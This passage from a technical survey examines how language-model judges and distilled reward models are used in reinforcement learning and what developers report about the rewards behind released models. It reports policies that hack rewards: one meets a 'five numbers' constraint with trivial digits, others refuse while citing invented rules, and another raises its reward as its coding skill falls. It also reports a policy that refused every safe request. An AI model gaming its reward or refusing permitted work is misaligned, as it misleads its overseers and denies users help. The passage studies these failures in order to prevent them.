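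Overlap shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of calls or their price. To save money as well, developers can make each call cheaper or call the judge less often.

### Judges that answer in one token

A judge that writes one token avoids the cost of reasoning. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a solution is correct and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The reward is

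$$r = \sigma(u) \text{ if } \sigma(u) \ge a, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad u = \frac{\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma(u)$ is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75, provided the threshold $a$ is at most 0.75.

They timed Qwen3-8B on 200 grade-school problems and checked how often it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one:

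| What the judge did | Time | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Answered yes or no | 49 s | 88.0% |
| Scored from 1 to 10 with a general rubric | 152 s | 74.5% |
| Scored from 1 to 10 with a reference solution | 360 s | 86.5% |

The one-token judge was the fastest and the most accurate, even though it had no reference solution. The test favors it somewhat because ties count as mistakes, and whole-number scores often tie.

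They also trained Qwen3-0.6B on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its average accuracy on the 2024 to 2026 contests was 12.4% before training and 12.3% after training on checked answers. Accuracy reached 13.9% with a one-token judge on the same problems, 15.6% when the judge also scored about 14,000 additional problems without known answers, and 17.5% when training combined the judge's scores with checked answers. The judge therefore helped most by making the additional problems usable.

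Shen and colleagues also combined a prompted judge with a trained reward model. The policy was Galactica-125M, a very small model, and the reward model was a 6.7-billion-parameter classifier trained to recognize correct solutions. The policy solved 33.1% of grade-school problems with the judge alone, 33.0% with the classifier alone, and 40.7% with an equal mix of the two. Two rewards with different weaknesses may be harder to exploit together, although Shen and colleagues don't test this explanation. In a related experiment with a different small policy, training collapsed under either reward alone, and adding checked answers prevented the collapse.

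The judges in Wang's experiments, which had at most 8 billion parameters, also answered in one token, and policies exploited them heavily. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used Qwen3.8-27B, which had resisted nearly all the tricks in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two versions of the model, an ordinary prompted judge that answers with an option letter and their company's version, which has an extra layer trained to output probabilities. They had both versions judge each solution with the options in both orders, and they calibrated the probabilities on 1,024 labeled solutions.

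| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy on 500 competition problems |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Prompted judge, one token | 75.5% |
| Judge with the trained layer | 76.8% |
| The correct answers | 76.9% |

Both judges improved the policy without seeing the correct answers. The 1.3-point difference between them could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Over the whole run, the average reward from the trained judge stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting it. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, and some of Wang's policies took longer to exploit their judges.

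The adjusted probabilities were less reliable on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

Developers can also call the judge less often by using it only where a reward model is likely to be wrong. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built in five steps.

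1. They train a pairwise reward model. It reads a prompt with two responses and outputs $g$, an estimate of how much better the first response is.
2. The model also measures how unfamiliar the pair is. It turns each pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, $\phi$. After training, a matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes the lists for all the training pairs, and the uncertainty of a new pair is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}.$$

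The value of $u$ is close to 1 when the new pair resembles many training pairs, and it grows as the resemblance weakens. If $u$ is at or below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's estimate, $p = g/u$. Above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the two responses. Its verdict counts as 2 if the first response is better, −2 if the second is better and 0 for a tie. The advantage of each rollout is its average difference from the other rollouts to the same prompt.

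Suppose the reward model estimates that, among the summaries of the flatmate post, C is better than A by 0.3, than D by 1.1 and than B by 2.4. If only the pair of C and A has an uncertainty above the threshold of 1.30, the group needs one judge call instead of six. DeepSeek-R1 compares that pair and prefers C, so 2 replaces 0.3, and C's advantage rises from 1.27 to (2 + 1.1 + 2.4)/3 = 1.83.

The system doesn't account for the uncertainty that arises when people disagree about which response is better. Such disagreement can produce a predicted difference near zero, and a stronger judge can't resolve it.

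Xu and colleagues first tested the system on the fixed pairs of RewardBench. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
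| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge closed about two thirds of the gap between the reward model and the judge. Those pairs took the judge longer, so counting calls overstates the time saved. In a fairer comparison at nearly equal time, 540 seconds spent on uncertain pairs gave 90.6%, while 541 seconds spent on random pairs gave 89.1%.

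On RM-Bench, where style often makes the worse response look better, the reward model was right on 68.0% of pairs and the judge on 88.1%. Sending the judge the 26.7% of pairs that least resembled the reward model's training data raised accuracy to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% when the same share was chosen at random. That closes less than half of the gap between the reward model and the judge, so the reward model must also have been wrong on many pairs that did resemble its training data.

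The gains for trained policies were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four rollouts each:

| Pairs sent to the judge in training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
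| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The Arena-Hard score rose from 28.1% to 29.8%, but each figure has a confidence interval of about two points either way. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge appeared to lower the score by 1.6 points. A strong judge's verdicts on so few pairs are unlikely to lower the score that much, so differences of this size are probably noise.

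The experiment also provides little evidence about distillation, because the reward model learned from 6,766 human preferences, not from DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. The researchers didn't train a policy on the judge alone, so we don't know how much of the judge's benefit the system captured. Such a run would have needed 116,736 comparisons, which would have taken just under ten hours at the researchers' limit of 200 requests per minute.

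With a fixed threshold, the number of calls to the judge should rise as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to stay within the judge's request limit. The reward model would then decide more of the unfamiliar pairs late in training, when its mistakes are probably most common.

### When routing pays

Sending pairs to the judge improves accuracy only if the judge is right more often than the reward model on those pairs. Suppose the judge receives 24% of pairs, and the reward model would have been right on 60% of them. If the judge is right on 80%, overall accuracy rises by 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 points. If those pairs are also hard for the judge and it is right on only 60%, overall accuracy does not change. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) derives a general version of this result for systems that pass hard questions to a more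 expensive model. The gain over random selection depends on how well the uncertainty score predicts the first model's mistakes and on how it relates to the later models' mistakes.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a routing system in which JEV, an inexpensive judge, evaluates each pair first and GPT-6 takes over when JEV's confidence is low. On 1,610 new pairs, the system sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On harder pairs, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the system had to send 74% to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, and saved only a quarter of the price.

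In a live test, the median verdict took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. The difference in medians overstates the benefit for training, because a training step that needs all its verdicts must wait for the slowest one.

The threshold is easy to get wrong. With about 100 labeled examples, picking the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Picking one that still looked safe after allowing for sampling error cut the risk to about 5%. These tests used fixed pairs, and a threshold chosen before training may stop working as the policy or the prompts change. The overconfident probabilities that Agnihotri and Kapoor saw on hard problems would make a threshold fail in this way.

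Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several small scoring layers on top of one language model and measuring how much their scores differ. Xu and colleagues object that scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no fixed zero, so the layers may disagree only about where zero lies. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods, addresses this with a training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. It found that the choice of method mattered less than the language model's size and whether that model had already been tuned as a reward model. Xu and colleagues built their reward model from a general chat model, so a better starting model might have improved its routing.

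### Returning the judge's verdicts to the reward model

The run with the most routing sent 21,363 pairs to DeepSeek-R1 for comparison, about three times as many as the reward model was trained on. The system used each verdict once and then discarded it. Xu and colleagues call training the reward model on these verdicts "a natural extension".

This would turn routing into a form of periodic retraining, with fresh labels where they would help the reward model most. Judge calls should also fall over time, since pairs like those already labeled would no longer count as unfamiliar. As with any retraining on fresh labels, the reward model would also learn the judge's mistakes.

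*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) comes close to this design. A reward model with an uncertainty estimate helps choose which responses to label, and a Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters labels them. But the loop produces a dataset for training separate reward models and policies, so the paper doesn't show what happens when the reward model learns from the judge while also training a policy. In early trials, the researchers replaced the judge with a Skywork reward model that scored higher on a standard accuracy test, but the models trained on its labels were significantly worse.

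### Adding graded rules to a reward model's score

A reward model and a judge can also score the same response on different qualities. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a system of this kind at OpenAI. A reward model trained on human preferences scores helpfulness, and a prompted judge checks short statements about safety, such as whether the response contains an apology or criticizes the user. The total reward is

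$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where most of the $\phi_i$ are the judge's probabilities that a statement is true. The rest combine these into the probability that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". Each response needs 13 to 18 statements, depending on whether the policy should refuse, decline with sympathy or comply.

To choose the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of 6,700 prompts. For a better response $a$ and a worse one $b$, fitting minimizes

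$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(b) - R(a)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to a proper refusal and 1.5 to a response with forbidden content. The loss reaches zero only when the rules add at least 2.3 more to the refusal's score than to the other response's, which puts the refusal at least one point ahead in total. Fitting about 20 weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per category were enough. Developers can therefore change the safety rules without retraining the reward model.

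The researchers compared three policies, with human evaluators from their own team:

| Reward | No forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Reward model also trained on human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness reward model plus graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The graded rules avoided most of the unnecessary refusals caused by the human labels, with some loss of safety. On a public set of unsafe requests, the three policies avoided forbidden content in 69%, almost 100% and 96% of responses.

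Mu and colleagues argue that turning instructions into labels can lose some of what the instructions say. Their first policy trained with human safety labels refused every safe request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. They had to fix the data before running the comparison above. They did not train a reward model on the judge's own verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether distilling the rules would have caused the same problem.

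The system needs a strong judge. The largest model, comparable in size to GPT-4, assessed 93.6% of the statements correctly, compared with only 74.8% for the next largest. Policies trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests.

### Judge bonuses that depend on a verifier

Programs can check exactly whether a response follows some instructions, but not whether the response is good. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that required exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4 and received full credit.

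Training on such checks encourages this behavior. Across five policies, the share of constraints met rose from 27% to 45%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the responses fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues tried adding a judge's bonus:

$$r = v + 0.1 \quad \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the judge's score exceeds } t, \qquad \text{otherwise } r = v.$$

Here $v$ is the share of constraints that the program accepts, and $t$ is the judge's average score on the training data. A response that meets none of the constraints gets no reward, whatever the judge's score, so developers could skip the judge for those responses. Each prompt has at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, and breaking one to win the bonus never raises the total reward.

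The small bonus can still have a large effect under standard GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward. If all eight rollouts meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the judge's bonus, so a policy that reliably meets the constraints could learn to exploit the judge.

They compared two judges with CALIF, their own method, which uses no judge. CALIF measures how likely the starting policy would be to write the response if the request had no constraints. It gives the bonus when this likelihood falls between the likelihoods of two reference responses from the starting policy, one written with the constraints and one without. A response above that range gets zero, since highly predictable text is often just repetition.

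| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B: constraints met | Qwen3-4B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting policy as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |

Training with the stronger judge gave both policies their highest quality ratings, but GPT-5.6 Sol assigned those ratings using the same instructions the judges had used in training. CALIF met more constraints and did better on most measures from three other benchmarks. It needs at most one extra forward pass per rollout, through a model that training already keeps in memory.

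## What developers report about the rewards behind released models

Most of the experiments so far trained small policies for a few hundred steps. Companies' technical reports show which rewards they have used to train their own models at a larger scale. These reports can show that a company used a method and was satisfied enough with the result to publish it. They rarely show that the method beat an alternative, because companies usually change the data and the starting model along with the reward, and they mainly describe the version they kept.

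### AI labels in a preference model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. They first fine-tuned a model on its own revised answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 such prompts, and a judge compared them. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, the two responses as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. The judge's probabilities for A and B served as soft labels. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model (their "preference model") on the mixture. Only this model supplied the reward during reinforcement learning.

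The model that wrote the pairs was also the starting policy, so the labels matched the policy's responses at first. Bai and colleagues expected this match to last at least through the early phases of training. But they describe no second round of labeling, and reinforcement learning added 965,442 prompts for which the reward model had no labels. Policies trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers.

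Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and judged that this helped. Each rewrite required new labels and a new reward model, but no new human annotation. They list this shorter cycle among their reasons for the method.

Bai and colleagues also compared several kinds of label. Without written reasoning, soft labels worked much better than labels that only named a winner. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were typically close to 0 or 1. Restricting them to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and restricting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. The restriction may help because, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. Without it, the reward model learns very large gaps from an overconfident judge, and Bai and colleagues saw policies drift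 towards extreme responses. They give no measurements for these comparisons. Still, the finding supports one explanation for why Lee and colleagues' reward model agreed with people less often when the judge had reasoned before labeling, which is that reasoning made the labels too extreme.

Crowdworkers rated the policies trained on AI labels as more harmless than policies trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was uneven, because the human labels came from an earlier period and probably favored evasive answers, while the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engage with a request and explain any objection. The experiments show that AI labels can replace human ones for harmlessness, but they include no policy that the judge scored directly, so they leave open whether distilling those labels is the best way to use them.

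### A judge that reads the safety specification

In Constitutional AI, the written principles affect the reward only through the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which the model that gives the reward can read the rules itself. OpenAI used it for the safety training of its o-series reasoning models, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
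2. A model receives safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, and writes responses whose reasoning refers to the rules.
3. A reward model with access to the specification filters these responses. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the policy on the remaining examples, so the policy learns to recall rules that it can no longer see.
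4. During reinforcement learning, the same reward model, again with access to the specification, provides an additional reward.

OpenAI calls this judge a reward model but doesn't state in its summary whether it trained the model to judge. It could be a prompted judge, or a trained one that takes rules as input, like the reward model of Sun and colleagues. Either way, OpenAI could change the reward by editing the specification. Changing the policy would take more work than with an ordinary prompted judge, because the policy has also learned the old rules from the fine-tuning examples, which OpenAI would presumably have to generate again.

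Access to the specification might also prevent one known exploit. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a policy earned high scores by refusing requests and quoting invented rules. A judge with the real rules in its prompt could check whether a quoted rule exists. But OpenAI uses the same judge for filtering and for reward, so a bad habit that the judge wrongly approves of would pass the filter and then be rewarded.

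OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safety training better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. But the comparison can't isolate what the judge contributed, because o1 differs from those models in many ways besides the reward, such as reasoning before it answers.

### 400 steps against a distilled reward model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a released model against a reward model distilled from a prompted judge, and reported the problems that arose. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. It averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. This left 66,000 pairs to train the helpfulness reward model.

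The reward model has the same architecture as R1, with an added layer that outputs the score. It therefore avoids the mismatch between a large judge and a small student that may have hurt the distilled policies of Lee and colleagues. Because of the filtering, however, the reward model never learned from close comparisons, even though GRPO often requires it to rank 16 similar responses to the same prompt.

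DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. This model evaluates the policy's reasoning as well as its answer, while the helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used rules instead of learned reward models. It says it avoided learned models because policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

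DeepSeek saw the policy exploit the helpfulness model too. As training continued, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, which is a form of early stopping.

The evidence for exploitation is suggestive, but a helpfulness reward doesn't measure programming ability. Part of the decline could be an ordinary trade-off in which the policy got better at conversation and worse at code. Falling human ratings on the same kind of general prompts would have been stronger evidence.

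Distillation may not have saved any judge calls. Four comparisons for each of 66,000 pairs make 264,000 calls, not counting the pairs that DeepSeek discarded. If the final stage kept the first stage's 512 rollouts per step, the last 400 steps produced 204,800 rollouts, some of which were scored by rules. Having DeepSeek-V3 score each rollout once would have taken fewer calls, but comparing all 120 pairs in each group of 16 would have taken about 1.5 million. However, DeepSeek could reuse its labels in other runs, and the reward model let it train without waiting for written verdicts.

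R1 scored 92.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 85.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The gain is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the training pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. A different model, GPT-4-Turbo, judged the benchmark, but R1 had still trained towards a similar standard.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1, describes a somewhat different reward model. The model checked responses against the correct answer when a question had a free-form one. For creative writing and similar tasks, its input was only the question and the response. Its preference data included the written reasoning that led to each reward, which DeepSeek believed would reduce exploitation on some tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues later found some support for this idea. When a student had copied its teacher's reasoning, policies could not easily exploit the student without also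 fooling the teacher.

### Three kinds of reward in Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen team matched the reward to the task. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning with more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, and three sources of reward:

- Rules check formats and other instructions that a program can verify.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a prompted judge, scores a response against a reference answer.
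- A reward model with a numerical output scores responses when no reference answer exists. It learned from human preferences, so it is not a distilled reward model in the sense used here.

The Qwen team chose the prompted judge because rules wrongly reject some correct answers. The same judge often accepted trivial answers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, yet Qwen3 evidently trained successfully with it. Perhaps the policy almost never wrote such answers, which would have kept exposure (as Lyu and colleagues define it) low. The Qwen team may also have used a better prompt or additional checks that it doesn't describe.

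Only the largest Qwen3 models went through this stage. The team trained the six smaller ones to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours. The rewards therefore influenced the smaller models only indirectly, through the larger models they learned from.

### Kimi K2's critic, updated during training

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to keep its judge up to date. In *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own responses to open-ended prompts, in a role that Moonshot calls the critic. (This critic compares finished responses, whereas the critic in older reinforcement learning methods predicts the reward to expect.)

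Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot used a mixture of public and internal preference data to teach the model to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, the critic compares the policy's responses in pairs and ranks them according to several rubrics. Core rubrics express the assistant's general values, prescriptive rubrics target known kinds of reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular instructions. Some criteria are mandatory, and the critic decides how to weigh the rest.

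Moonshot also keeps updating the critic, using the results of checks on the policy's new responses to problems with checkable answers. Suppose the policy develops a confident style that makes wrong solutions look right, and the critic starts to prefer it. When a program shows that a confident solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, the update weakens the critic's preference for that style. If the change carries over to other tasks, the critic will also favor the style less in essays.

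This addresses staleness more directly than a fixed reward model does, because the critic learns from the current policy's responses. Using a program to grade checkable problems also avoids the mistakes that fresh labels from a judge would pass on.

The new evidence covers only checkable tasks, which is the method's weakness. If the policy learns to praise the structure of its own essays, mathematics problems will not reveal this habit or correct the critic. Moonshot would have to rely on the prescriptive rubrics instead. It is uncertain how much of the critic's learning carries over between tasks. Xie and colleagues' classifiers kept most of their accuracy between science and medicine, but both subjects used the same kind of question and rubric.

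Moonshot credits the whole procedure with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. The description includes no comparison with a fixed critic, so it doesn't show how much updating the critic contributed.

Kimi K2's training method also differs from GRPO in how it treats small differences in reward. For each response $y_i$ to a prompt, it minimizes

$$\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^2,$$

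where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward in the group, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\tau$ controls the size of the change. The loss is zero when the logarithm equals $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. With an invented $\tau$ of 0.5, a response that scores 0.1 above average should become about 22% likelier, and one that scores 0.001 above average only 0.2% likelier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could give both responses the same advantage. The benefit depends on how Moonshot turns the critic's rankings into numbers, which it doesn't specify. If it uses evenly spaced ranks, near-ties would still produce full-sized differences.

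Other judges handle narrower tasks. When a program can't check an instruction, a language model decides whether the response followed it, and a further check catches responses that falsely claim to have followed it. A separately trained judge flags factual claims that the context doesn't support. Moonshot also penalizes responses that exceed a length limit, which makes it harder to exploit a judge by writing longer responses, a common problem.

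### One network as policy and judge

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses reward models with a numerical output for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the same network both to respond and to judge.

The judge therefore changes with every update to the policy, but it may not stay accurate. It needs correct verdicts to learn from, and DeepSeek mentions only a small, varied set of human annotations and does not explain how it rewards a verdict. Because the policy and the judge are the same network, they may also share misconceptions. This happened with Zhou's small model, which learned from its own verdicts, but that model had not been trained to judge, and DeepSeek's joint training is meant to provide such training.

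DeepSeek says the new design scores responses very robustly and performs better with few annotations, but it gives no figures. The change of method is still mild evidence for the new design, because DeepSeek chose it for its next generation of models after distilling a reward model for R1 and seeing a policy exploit it. Other changes between the two generations, such as a more capable policy, may explain why it became practical for the policy to judge its own responses.

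The judge does not score the released model directly. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialists, for example in mathematics or programming, and then combines them through on-policy distillation. Here, distillation means copying the specialists' behavior, not their judgments. The final model $\pi_\theta$ writes its own responses and learns to match the next-token probabilities of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$, by minimizing

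$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each specialist. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. Since the final model isn't maximizing a judge's score, it has no incentive to find new exploits at this stage. But if a specialist has already learned one, the final model can copy it.

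*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps the sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. DeepSeek concentrated on generating tasks that come with reference solutions and reward signals, and attributes essentially all the improvement to better data and training environments. It does not mention a judge in its account of the pipeline, but it may still use one to compare free-form answers with reference solutions. The account suggests that DeepSeek expected more from making tasks checkable than from changing how it trains on them.

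### What the reports leave out

The table compares the learned rewards. The last column covers only comparisons that developers report alongside their descriptions of the reward.

| System | What the judge scores | How it learned to judge | Refreshed during policy training | What it sees besides the prompt and response | Comparison reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: Constitutional AI | Every rollout, through the reward model | AI labels for harmlessness, human labels for helpfulness | No refresh described | Nothing; the labeling judge saw one principle per pair | Types of label, without numbers |
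| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Responses that rules can't check | Preference data with written reasoning | Not stated | A reference answer, if one exists | None |
| OpenAI: deliberative alignment | Fine-tuning examples, then rollouts | Not stated | Not stated | The safety specification | o1 against other models, not against another reward |
| *DeepSeek-R1*: helpfulness | Final answers to general prompts, in the last 400 steps | 66,000 pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3 | No refresh described | Nothing | None |
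| *DeepSeek-R1*: safety | Whole responses, including reasoning, in the last 400 steps | Responses labeled safe or unsafe | No refresh described | Nothing | None |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report*: prompted judge | Responses to prompts with a reference answer | No special training described | No refresh described | The reference answer | None |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report*: reward model | Responses to prompts without one | Human preferences | Not stated | Nothing | None |
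| *Kimi K2 Technical Report*: critic | Pairs of rollouts on open-ended prompts | Preference data, then checkable problems | Yes, continuously | Rubrics | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The specialists' rollouts on tasks that are hard to verify | Reinforcement learning, jointly with the policy | Yes, with every policy update | Rubrics | None |

No row numerically compares a prompted judge with a reward model distilled from it. The cost of training doesn't fully explain why this comparison is missing. DeepSeek reported that the main R1 training run, excluding the earlier R1-Zero model and the creation of fine-tuning data, took 41,000 GPU hours, or $82,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Repeating only the last 400 steps with DeepSeek-V3 as a direct judge would have cost less than that, excluding the cost of running the judge. A second version of one of the much larger training runs of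 2026 could cost far more.

These accounts disclose too little to classify the current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Constitutional AI describes research models from 2022 and doesn't show whether Anthropic's later models learn from a distilled reward model, a prompted judge or both. OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment covers only safety training. Its system card for o1 describes the model as trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning, a statement that doesn't identify the source of the reward. Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues experimented with Google's models, but their papers don't describe how Google trained the versions it released.
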